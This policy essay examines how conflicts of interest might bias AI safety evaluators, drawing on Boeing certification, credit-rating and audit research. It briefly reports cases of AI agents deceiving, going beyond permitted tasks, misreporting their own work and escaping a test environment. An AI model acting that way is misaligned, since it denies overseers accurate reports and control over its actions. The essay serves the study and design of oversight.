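The best evidence in the executives' favor is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at completing complex tasks, so OpenAI gave up a more capable product.

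Here the staff produced an unwelcome result and the company acted on it. But OpenAI had unusual reasons for caution so soon after the Hugging Face attack, and it had another product to sell. That week it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an updated version of a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Customers would also have noticed Astra's faults quickly, and they would not have wanted to pay for an agent that misreported its own work. Executives would face a harder test with a model that was pleasant to use but slightly too helpful with virology.

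OpenAI's directors have delayed launches too. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback. He said its requests for more data had also caused delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticizes OpenAI's restructuring, reports his testimony and calls it encouraging, although the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

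### The missing case of a biased evaluator

No investigation seems to have publicly found that an in-house evaluator at a frontier developer slanted a safety result. A case would be easier to miss at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, because less is public about their testing than about testing at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The closest cases are only partly comparable. METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 but did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 team had fudged the model's results a little by using different versions of it for different benchmarks. Those results concerned performance, not safety, and LeCun did not run the team and had fallen out with Meta over its direction. If he is right, though, staff at a frontier developer have skewed results to make a model look good.

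OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, not of biasing results. The researchers call the accusation a pretext and say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this.

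The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that evaluators are unbiased. A short deadline affects a whole team, while an evaluator who counts one attempt instead of five may be the only person who knows why. If each witness independently had a 5% chance of telling a reporter, a deadline with 30 witnesses would have about a 79% chance of becoming public, compared with 5% for a choice with one witness. People who resign in protest also have more reason to criticize their bosses than themselves. The lack of cases does suggest that crude falsification is uncommon, since it would usually need several people's cooperation.

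Some failures may have nothing to do with anyone's interests. On June 27, 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cyber evaluation. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. No public evidence shows that an executive pressed them or that their shares influenced them, and they may have misjudged the danger. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule on alarms is a better remedy for misjudgment than any rule on conflicts of interest.

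### Boeing engineers who certify for the regulator

Aviation offers better evidence about pressure from above, because investigators obtained surveys and internal messages. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has too few staff to review Boeing's new designs fully and relies on company employees for much of the work, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). A unit of about 1,000 Boeing engineers certifies on the FAA's behalf that the company's designs meet safety rules, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. The engineers answer to the FAA for this work, but Boeing pays them. The FAA used to appoint such engineers, and they reported to it directly. Since 2009, Boeing has selected them and they have reported to Boeing managers.

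Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, while it was developing the 737 MAX. DeFazio and Larsen, the two members of Congress who led the House investigation of the MAX, report that 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Business Insider reports that respondents named workload and schedule as major causes. More than 80% were nevertheless confident in the procedures for dealing with excessive pressure. The survey covered several airliners, not only the MAX. Bloomberg reports that an individual gave the survey to Congress and that Boeing had not included it in the documents it handed over. Two senior Boeing officials dismissed the concerns when committee staff asked about them.

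A ban on owning Boeing shares would not have given any of these engineers a lighter workload or a later deadline.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how a commercial goal shaped decisions on the MAX. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the new one without simulator training. In 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly both types interchangeably. In 2014 it announced that pilots would need no simulator training, more than two years before the FAA decided.

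Boeing already had contrary evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS, new flight-control software, activated. He found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result. MCAS later played a key role in two crashes that killed 346 people.

The committee's account also makes it harder to separate the executives' motives from those of the staff. The chief technical pilot for the 737 boasted that he had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator training, and Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for developing the cheaper training. He seems to have adopted management's goal as his own, and managers don't need to threaten staff who have done that.

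#### The 2020 law

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act makes it illegal, punishable by a civil penalty, for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with these engineers' certification work. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning duties that conflict with that work. Engineers must report interference to a designated office in the company, which must investigate and inform the FAA. The FAA now approves each new member of the unit, and the company may not stop members from talking to FAA staff.

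AI developers could learn most from the rule on conflicting duties. A manager can spoil a test without ever mentioning a score, by assigning the evaluator to help with a product launch that week. The law protects less well against a schedule that leaves everyone too little time, because a tight deadline is arguably neither a threat nor a conflicting duty.

#### Pressure after the crashes

Later surveys suggest that pressure has eased, although the questions and samples differed. The figures from 2019 onward come from AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*.

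| Year | Who ran the survey | Engineers who perceived pressure or interference | Engineers who feared the consequences of reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 44% | 37% |
| 2021 | FAA, with a sample of the unit | 35% said the environment did not support their independence | No separate figure |
| 2022 | A Harvard professor, for Boeing | Just under 14% | 24% |

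In 2022, 71% of the engineers responded, so the 14% who still perceived interference were about 100 people. Eugene Soltes, the professor who ran the survey, said they mostly cited past examples, and that around 20% of employees at any large multinational fear retaliation. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA engineer, called the 24% "a terrible result". Dostert is right to expect more of a company whose employees certify its aircraft, but Soltes's comparison suggests that no developer should expect to bring the figure close to zero.

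The law does not explain all of the improvement, because some changes came before it. In 2020, David Shepardson of Reuters reported that Boeing had set up a new organization to investigate complaints of undue pressure, and that the FAA had proposed a $1.25 million fine over pressure on staff who did oversight work for the FAA.

The 2020 act also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's reorganization of the unit's management had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture.

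In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressured a member to approve a 737 MAX that the member had determined did not comply, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. If the allegation is correct, the law did not prevent the pressure, but the regulator found out and could seek a penalty.

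Boeing needs an authorized engineer's approval, so a manager in a hurry has to persuade or threaten that engineer. An executive at an AI developer can leave the evaluator's score alone and decide that the risk is acceptable. Direct pressure on evaluators may therefore be rarer than at Boeing, and rules that protect only the score may achieve less. Unlike Boeing's authorized engineers, AI evaluators also do not act for a regulator that could enforce a ban on interference.

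### Controls on pressure from above

The table shows how the main controls apply to two versions of the 40-task test. In one, executives allow only two days for testing. In the other, the evaluator has enough time and both scores, but reports only the score of 17 to protect the value of her shares.

| Control | Executives allow two days | Evaluator hides the 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test time | Works: the launch waits for all 200 attempts | No effect |
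| Recorded dissent | Works if someone with power reads it | Works only if a colleague knows and objects |
| Ban on interference | Stops threats and conflicting duties, but perhaps not a general deadline | No effect |
| Direct access to the board | Works if directors are willing to delay | Works only if a colleague knows and uses it |
| Pay set without product leaders | Makes it safer for her to object | Removes the hope of a bonus but leaves her shares |
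| Separation of duties | Little effect, since everyone has the same two days | Works: a colleague holds the full record |
| Ban on evaluators' shares | No effect | Removes her motive |
| Limits on trading, gifts and job moves | No effect | Remove other motives, but not this one |

A fixed testing period would have helped most with GPT-4o. A developer could promise at least 15 working days between the delivery of the final model and the launch decision, and restart the period if engineers change the model substantially. Minor updates could have a shorter period. The executives who choose launch dates should not be able to waive the rule alone, so a waiver could require board approval and a notice in the system card.

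Recorded dissent means that an evaluator can attach an objection to her results in her own words, such as "We planned five attempts per task and had time for two." Nobody else may edit the objection, and it goes to the board as well as the executives. It matters who receives it. Boeing staff described the "catastrophic" simulator result in an internal email in 2012, but the FAA never received it, so the email did no good.

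A ban on interference would forbid managers from asking for a lower score, threatening an evaluator or moving her to other work mid-test. The 2024 panel's finding about pay suggests that such a ban needs another rule to support it. An evaluator probably won't report a manager who can still cut her bonus. Keeping product leaders out of decisions on evaluators' pay therefore guards against both pressure from her superiors and her own hopes of promotion.

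None of these three controls stops an executive who sees an honest score of 23 and launches anyway. Directors can stop that executive if the lead evaluator can bring them the result without asking the executive first. Kolter's testimony shows that OpenAI's directors have sometimes used this power. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that these part-time directors have dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. It also notes that two recent appointees to OpenAI's boards run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI, so the directors may need conflict-of-interest rules too.

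## Whether conflict-of-interest rules change what raters report

A rule that bars OpenAI's customers from its board, or evaluators from owning shares, is useful only if it changes what people report or decide. Nobody appears to have measured this for AI evaluators. The closest work, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), maps who publishes evaluations and where the gaps are. It counted 248 sources published after a model's release, of which 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, a developer reported results for both its own model and other companies' models. A researcher could use those 20 to check whether developers score their own models more favorably than outsiders do, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

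*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that commercial incentives put pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off too early. This fits the complaints from OpenAI's staff, but it does not show which rule would help a developer. The evidence on rules comes from finance and auditing, where there are hundreds of raters and researchers can often find out later who was right.

### Hopes of a job at the rated company

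Credit analysts often leave rating agencies to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) tested whether analysts rate these companies more favorably before leaving, by comparing their ratings with those of other agencies. If a company had improved, the other agencies would probably raise their ratings too, so a higher rating from the departing analyst alone is more likely to reflect her next job.

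The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, and those ratings became less informative about the companies' credit quality. They showed no sign of inflating their ratings of other companies, so general leniency doesn't explain the difference. The companies may simply have hired analysts who sincerely thought well of them, but investors would still have received misleading ratings.

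Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, took a more favorable view of job moves. She followed 245 analysts at Moody's and the 24,406 ratings of securitized debt (bonds backed by pools of loans) they issued between 2000 and 2009. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals for Moody's to rate. A separate team at Moody's adjusts ratings after analysts issue them, so Kempf could judge each analyst's accuracy by those corrections.

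Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at one of these banks. Kempf also looked at changes in analysts' job prospects that had little to do with their own work, such as a jump in the banks' demand for staff. When the chance of a job rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%. The prospect of a better job apparently made analysts work harder.

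Both studies can be right. Cornaggia and her coauthors looked at the companies that analysts rate, while Kempf looked at banks that arrange many deals and want people who understand those deals. Kempf also found some favoritism, since optimism about a bank's deals raised an analyst's chance of a job there, although general optimism did not help analysts get hired. According to ProMarket's report on an earlier draft, analysts who took such jobs became less accurate about their future employers' securities in their last year at Moody's.

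Stock analysts seem to behave similarly. Business Insider describes a study by Ben Lourie of UCLA on analysts who went to work for a company they had covered. In the year before they joined, they set higher price targets for that company than other analysts did and were more pessimistic about its competitors.

Serafeim and Wu (2017) found that analysts who forecast banks' earnings favored banks that might employ them. For these banks, they made relatively optimistic forecasts at the start of the year and relatively pessimistic ones at the end, which would make it easier for the banks to beat expectations. The analysts did not do this for banks that were unlikely to hire them.

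Kempf concludes that a ban on moving to companies the analyst has recently rated would do less harm than a ban on joining the industry at all. Under the narrower ban, an outside evaluator who assessed Anthropic in June could not join Anthropic for the next six months but could join Google DeepMind. The narrower ban would help less at METR, where someone who had worked on assessments of both OpenAI and Anthropic could join neither.

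The hope of transferring to a product team may likewise lead some in-house evaluators to do better work, since finding a capability everyone else missed is a good way to impress engineers. Kempf's results therefore favor a look-back review over a ban on transfers, because the review targets last-minute favors but keeps the incentive to do good work.

### Bias that people do not notice in themselves

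In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied people who were trying to be fair. They gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor.

The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The difference was only narrowly statistically significant, and the cases were hypothetical. But the auditors had good reason to be on guard, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The more experienced auditors did no better.

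A second experiment tested whether money was the cause. It put 112 people in groups of four, and each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same information about a company that a panel of experts had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation and could earn a bonus if it was within $3 million of the experts' figure.

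The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role might have influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but their valuations were about $4.2 million below the experts'.

Some agents received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some could win future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations. The bias appeared again in a third experiment, in which every agent received a flat fee.

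This weakens the case for relying mainly on a ban on shares, because an evaluator with no shares still works for the developer and may come to see the evidence from its side. But the second experiment had only 56 agents, fewer than 20 for each type of pay, and they were playing for a few dollars. It could easily have missed an effect of money, and an evaluator with $2 million in shares has far more at stake. Paying evaluators in cash may still help, but it probably won't make them impartial.

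The results also weaken the case for a signed attestation, since people who don't notice their bias will sign without hesitation. Moore and colleagues similarly argue that criminal penalties assume people know when they are biased. Choosing the scoring rule before anyone sees the scores is a better remedy, because it works even if the evaluator doesn't know she is biased.

### Disclosing the conflict

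Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt, and outside evaluators' own standard relies on it heavily. But an experiment published by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005 suggests that disclosing a conflict can make advice more biased. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look, with help from advisers who had seen the jar better. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. These advisers exaggerated more when the guessers knew about the incentive than when it was secret. The guessers allowed for the conflict, but not enough, and their guesses got worse.

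Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning, or they may expect the listener to discount what they say. In his doctoral dissertation, Cain later examined which kinds of organization might reduce or worsen these problems.

Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, studied how share prices and trading volumes responded when stock analysts changed their recommendations. The response suggested that investors recognized analysts' conflicts and discounted their opinions accordingly, even during the late-1990s stock bubble. A stock's performance in the year after a revised recommendation was unrelated to the severity of the analyst's conflicts.

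Investors can usually compare several analysts' opinions of the same stock, and they soon learn whose advice loses money. A reader of a system card is more like the person guessing at coins, because the developer has examined the model closely and she has not. If the card discloses that 31 of 34 evaluators own shares, she knows to be suspicious but not whether to add two or ten solved tasks to the score.

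Disclosure is still useful to specialists such as Bak-Coleman, who know what to look for. But a developer that can remove a conflict shouldn't merely disclose it.

### Adjustments on top of a rating model

A rating agency, like an evaluation team, starts with a calculation and then applies judgment. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied how one leading agency used that judgment in rating 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells investors slices of the income, and the safest slice normally gets the top rating, AAA. The agency's model calculated how large the AAA slice of each deal could be, and the agency could then make it larger or smaller.

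In a 2009 draft that covers deals issued from 1997 to 2007, Griffin and Tang report that 84% of the agency's adjustments made the AAA slice larger. On average, adjustments added 12.1% of the deal to it. The agency added the most to the weakest deals. For the fifth of deals with the smallest AAA slices under the model, the slice was 42.6% of the deal before adjustment, and the agency added another 26.8%. It added almost nothing for the fifth with the largest slices.

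Griffin and Tang found that several factors the agency's model might have left out, such as a manager's skill or insurance on the deal, did not account for the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, so the adjustments seem to have made the ratings worse.

The study cannot establish why the analysts made the adjustments. The SEC had examined more than two million emails and found little beyond a few embarrassing ones. Griffin and Tang found the pattern by comparing the model's results with the published ratings, which they could do without knowing anyone's motives.

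Competition may be part of the explanation. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that credit rating agencies adjusted ratings upward when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. Outside evaluators could face the same pressure if developers can choose among them, since an evaluator with strict methods may lose work to one that counts a single attempt.

For an AI evaluator, the nearest equivalent of these adjustments is the choice of elicitation method. A developer could set a standard method for each test, record the score it gives, and let evaluators use a different method only if they record the new score beside the original. Suppose evaluators changed the method 20 times and 17 of the changes made the model look safer. If each change were equally likely to make the model look safer or less safe, the chance of 17 or more making it look safer would be about 0.13%.

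That would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove misconduct, because the standard method might exaggerate danger and need correcting. For collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), later downgrades helped show whether such corrections were justified. A developer would have to commission a more thorough test of the same model and see which of the two scores it supported.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

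All the studies of actual ratings described so far share a weakness, which is that nobody assigned the conflicts at random. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did better. Industrial plants there had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator and randomly placed half of 473 plants under a new system with four parts:

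1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee that was high enough to cover the cost of honest work.
3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat the auditors' readings, with a 20% chance of a visit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these visits showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system made such reports 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one. The plants responded by polluting less.

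The old system already had conflict-of-interest rules. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, audit teams needed recertification every two years, and auditors whose reports were inaccurate could lose their certificates. But the regulator hardly used the reports, and plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to do one properly. Rotation wasn't enough while the plant still chose and paid its auditor, although the experiment did not test rotation by itself.

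The experiment by Duflo and colleagues also did not test the four parts separately. They have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but it does not come from the random assignment. A developer that copied only the repeat tests could not count on a similar improvement.

The experiment is good support for a pooled fund that assigns outside evaluators to developers. But Gujarat's regulator could make a plant accept its assigned auditor, while *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that outside evaluation of AI relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

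In-house evaluators have only one employer, so they cannot be randomly assigned or centrally paid, but their tests can be repeated. If a second team repeated a random 20% of tests, an evaluator who slanted ten results would have about an 89% chance of having at least one checked. Like an outside evaluator, the second team would need to choose its own method, or it would only reproduce the first team's result.

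### Wall Street after the scandals

Two sets of American reforms show what happened when regulators changed the rules for a whole industry, though without the benefit of random assignment.

#### Stock analysts and the 2003 settlement

The Global Research Analyst Settlement barred investment bankers from influencing analysts' pay at twelve large banks, and regulators tightened the rules for the rest of the industry around the same time. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan et al., 2009) found that analysts made fewer optimistic recommendations after these changes. Analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than other analysts to recommend its shares, but they were still reluctant to criticize it. Recommendations became less informative overall, partly because neutral and negative ones became more common but less informative.

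In *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, Larocque (2017) describes a study with two coauthors that examined the twelve banks in the settlement separately from other banks. To test whether analysts favored their bank's clients, they compared each recommendation from 1998 to 2009 with the median for the same stock. After the settlement, this bias fell by as much as 81% at the twelve banks but stayed strong at other banks, which had to follow only the industry-wide rules.

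The two studies differ on how much of the bias disappeared. This may be because Larocque and her coauthors counted more kinds of business ties, including debt underwriting and merger advice, and because an average over all banks can hide the difference between the two groups.

FINRA's Rule 2241, which seemed the easiest finance rule for AI developers to copy, grew out of the industry-wide rules. If those rules had little effect, a developer that copies the text may achieve little. Larocque attributes the improvement at the twelve banks to investigation and punishment, which made biased research more expensive. But those banks also had stricter rules, and the study can't fully separate the effects of the rules from those of the investigation and punishment. A developer that adopts such rules voluntarily will face no comparable punishment.

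The bias that remained at the twelve banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, and their replacements showed none. Larocque thinks the banks may have changed their hiring, training or culture. Similar change through staff replacement would take years at a developer with low turnover, but most evaluation teams are young and growing, and new staff will learn whatever habits the team already has.

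A court released the twelve banks from the settlement in December 2025, so researchers can now check whether the banks' analysts become more generous to clients again. If they do, the rules probably helped restrain them. Otherwise, the change in culture may have outlasted the rules.

Tighter rules on one conflict can also leave another in place. Serafeim and Wu found that analysts favored possible future employers more strongly after the settlement.

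#### Rating agencies after the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made rating agencies easier to sue and easier for the SEC to punish. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compares corporate bond ratings before and after the law, using data from 2006 to 2012. It counts a speculative (risky) rating as a false warning if the issuer did not default within a year.

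The odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high after the law. A 20% chance, for example, would have risen to about 32%. Investors also paid less attention to downgrades, which cut a bond's price by an average of 1.02% before the law and 0.65% after it.

Dimitrov and colleagues explain this by the risks the agencies faced. An agency could expect trouble if it gave a good rating to a company that then failed, but was unlikely to be sued over a poor rating for a company that survived. Low ratings were therefore safer for the agencies, and investors learned to discount them. The study is evidence about penalties. It does not test the law's rules on internal controls and governance, which the SEC had not finished writing in April 2014, so it provides little evidence about whether AI developers should separate evaluators from product teams.

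The definition of a false warning is also harsh, since a risky bond can still survive the year. The economy was recovering from a severe recession when the law took effect. Dimitrov and his coauthors tried to adjust for this, but a simple before-and-after comparison cannot do so completely.

Ratings of American state governments moved the other way. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that Standard & Poor's gave states higher and more stable ratings after the law, with fewer downgrades. The agency may have been less afraid of lawsuits over state ratings, since states are very different borrowers from companies. Or the law may have influenced the ratings of both groups less than these studies suggest.

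Excessive caution by raters can also harm the companies they rate. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Dodd-Frank Act than similar companies without ratings.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by punishing evaluators only for the dangers they miss. An evaluator who could lose her job over a missed danger, but would lose nothing over a false alarm, has a strong incentive to report that every new model crosses the threshold. Many people would accept some unnecessary delays to avoid a catastrophe, but executives who come to expect a warning about every model will pay less attention to a correct one.

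### Which rules have evidence behind them

| Rule | Main evidence | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors, pooled pay, repeat tests and pay for accuracy | Duflo and colleagues: false reports became 80% less likely | Causal, but only for the whole package |
| No move to a company the rater has just rated | Cornaggia and colleagues and Kempf: raters favor future employers | Correlational: the bias exists, but neither study tested a ban |
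| No move to the industry at all | Kempf: good job prospects made analysts more accurate | Partly causal evidence against it |
| Analysts kept apart from bankers, with punishment | Larocque: bias fell by up to 81% | Correlational |
| Industry-wide rules without that punishment | Larocque: strong bias remained; Kadan and colleagues are more positive | Conflicting |
| Heavier penalties for generous ratings | Dimitrov and colleagues: more false warnings | Correlational evidence against it |
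| A standard method, with a record of every departure | Griffin and Tang: large adjustments preceded downgrades | Correlational: the bias exists, but the study did not test the rule |
| Disclosure of conflicts | The coin experiment and Agrawal and Chen | Conflicting |
| No shares in the rated company | Moore and colleagues: people on flat pay were still biased | No direct test |
| Rotation | Duflo and colleagues: false reports were common despite a three-year limit | No direct test |
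| Attestations, look-back reviews and gift limits | None of these studies | None |

A rule may still be a good one without evidence from studies. For example, an evaluator who sells her shares clearly no longer profits when the price goes up. But developers have limited time and goodwill for new rules, and the table gives them a reason to start with repeat tests and records of evaluators' discretionary decisions, and to leave gift limits for later, especially for in-house staff.

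### Few evaluators, large shareholdings and no answer key

There are fewer AI evaluators than these raters, and no single developer will learn much from its own before-and-after figures. To detect a drop in reassuring judgments from 29% to 21%, the same gap as in the auditor experiment, a developer would need about 450 judgments under the old rule and 450 under the new one, by the usual statistical standards. A developer that releases three models a year and makes ten threshold judgments about each would take 30 years to collect all 900. To learn more, developers would have to pool their records.

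Shareholdings are another difference that makes the existing evidence less useful, because none of these studies measured how people rate a company when most of their wealth is in its shares. The nearest parallel in finance concerns the employer rather than individual raters. Witnesses told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Moody's had pushed its staff to focus on revenue and market share after it became a listed company. Anthropic has also just become a listed company, though its evaluators owned shares long before that.

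The lack of a settled right answer is harder to work around. A pollution reading has a true value, and a bond eventually defaults or pays, but nobody knows how many of the 40 tasks the model could have solved with the best possible elicitation. A developer could create a right answer for some tests by training a model to hide a skill and then asking its evaluators to find it. If they missed the skill in three out of ten such models, executives would know roughly how much to trust a reassuring result. But this would measure competence better than honesty, because no launch would depend on the result.

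Developers also have to decide who writes the rules. AI developers are currently writing their own, but people are poor judges of rules that affect them. Research described by Carnegie Mellon University found signs of motivated bias in how both physicians and financial planners judged conflict-of-interest policies. George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, thinks professionals should be involved in drafting their own policies, but notes that medicine and finance have generally made their own rules.

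Researchers could test evaluators' bias directly at little expense. They could give the logs of the 40-task test to evaluators from several companies, tell a random half that the model was their own employer's and the other half that it was a rival's, and ask each to choose a scoring rule. The researchers would not need to know which rule was right, because any large difference between the groups would come from the name on the model. If 130 evaluators each judged seven such cases, the resulting 910 judgments should be roughly enough to detect a bias as large as the auditors', though it would take more if each person tended to give the same answer every time.

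## Whether monitoring evaluators' communications protects the results or silences staff

A comparison of hundreds of judgments can show that evaluators as a group are biased, but it can't show what happened in a single test. If the evaluator in the 40-task cyberattack test published the score of 17 and left out the score of 23, the run logs would show the omission, and her messages might show why she did it. Her manager may have asked for the lower score, or she may have thought one attempt was the fairer measure.

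Supporters of monitoring want the developer to keep evaluators' messages and sometimes read them. Critics fear that an evaluator who expects her employer to read her messages will stop writing down her doubts and stop asking outsiders whether she is right.

### Six methods and what each could catch

| Method | What it could catch in the 40-task test | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retention: the company keeps every work message for a fixed period | The exchange in which two people agreed to leave out 23, if someone later has a reason to look | Anything they said aloud |
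| Access logs: a system records who opened, changed or copied each file | She changed the scoring rule ten minutes after opening both scores | Why she changed it |
| Keyword or AI review: software searches messages and flags some for a person to read | A manager's request for "a cleaner number" | A request in words that sound innocent |
| Approved channels: staff may discuss work only on systems the company records | A colleague who moves the discussion to a private app | What they said there |
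| Searches of personal phones | An unreleased score that she sent to a friend or a trader | Messages that have already disappeared |
| A compliance officer present at sensitive conversations | A manager who asks for a lower score in the meeting | A manager who asks in the corridor |

Access logs probably offer the most benefit for the effort, since they record what people did and not just what they chose to write. Griffin and Tang's study of CDO ratings also supports this, since it found the pattern in the ratings and not in the emails.

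Automatic review of messages produces many false alarms. Suppose 30 evaluators each send 50 messages a day for 250 working days, or 375,000 messages a year, and ten of those show real misconduct. Software that flags 90% of the bad messages and 1% of the innocent ones would flag about 3,760, including nine of the bad ones. A reviewer would read about 15 flagged messages every working day and find one that showed misconduct about every six weeks. People who are worried about a test use much the same words as people who are rigging one, so the false alarms would include a lot of ordinary complaints about deadlines and executives.

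Searching an evaluator's phone can expose messages to her doctor, her lawyer or a regulator, as well as messages about work. California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask staff for their personal messages. It makes an exception for messages reasonably believed to be relevant to a misconduct investigation, but the employer may use them only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

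The compliance officer has the same role as the chaperone in the research analyst settlement, and would be as much of a nuisance in an evaluator's daily talks with engineers. But she could be useful at the one or two meetings per release when an executive and an evaluator discuss a borderline score.

### What financial firms have to keep

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep messages about their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. They must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with a complete trail of every change. Rule 17g-2 similarly requires credit rating agencies to keep internal and external messages about determining, changing or withdrawing a rating for three years, along with the names of the analysts and of whoever approved the rating.

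Rule 17g-2 also requires a rating agency to record why its final rating of an asset-backed security differs materially from the rating implied by a quantitative model, if that model was a substantial part of the rating process. This requirement would suit AI evaluation well, as a developer could require the same note whenever an evaluator departs from the standard elicitation method.

The SEC requires auditors of listed companies to keep relevant records for seven years, explicitly including material that is inconsistent with their final conclusions. Under such a rule, the evaluator could still publish 17 but would have to keep the 23 on file.

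FINRA's Rule 3110 requires brokerage firms to read some of the messages they keep. A firm can decide how much to review according to the risk, but it must record who reviewed a message, when, and what the firm did about any significant problem. Opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it. Messages between research analysts and other departments about the contents of a research report are one example FINRA's guidance gives of what needs attention. An AI developer could similarly have reviewers read what product managers write to evaluators about a pending score, but not what evaluators write to one another about a strange result.

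In September 2024 the SEC penalized six rating agencies for failing to preserve electronic messages, some of which staff had sent outside approved channels. Moody's and Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $20 million each, Fitch $8 million, A.M. Best $1 million, HR Ratings de México $250,000 and Demotech $100,000, for a total of $49.35 million. All except A.M. Best and Demotech also had to hire compliance consultants. The Moody's penalty was about one day's revenue for its parent company, which took in about $7.1 billion that year.

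The SEC penalized the agencies because missing messages prevent a regulator from reconstructing how an agency reached a rating, including whether anyone pressured the analyst. It did not need to show that any rating was wrong. In finance, the employer stores the messages, but an outside examiner can demand them and decide what to look for. When an AI developer borrows these rules, the employer is usually the one reading the messages, and it has its own interest in a reassuring result.

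Lawsuits can sometimes give outsiders access to internal messages. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the case goes ahead, the state can seek the company's messages through discovery. But discovery is a slow way to learn about a test, and it starts after the harm has occurred.

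### What AI developers record

Anthropic has the most ambitious published plan, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". It wants to keep comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behavior by human and AI insiders. The goal appears in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced in February 2026. Anthropic treats the roadmap's goals as public targets against which it will grade itself, not as binding commitments.

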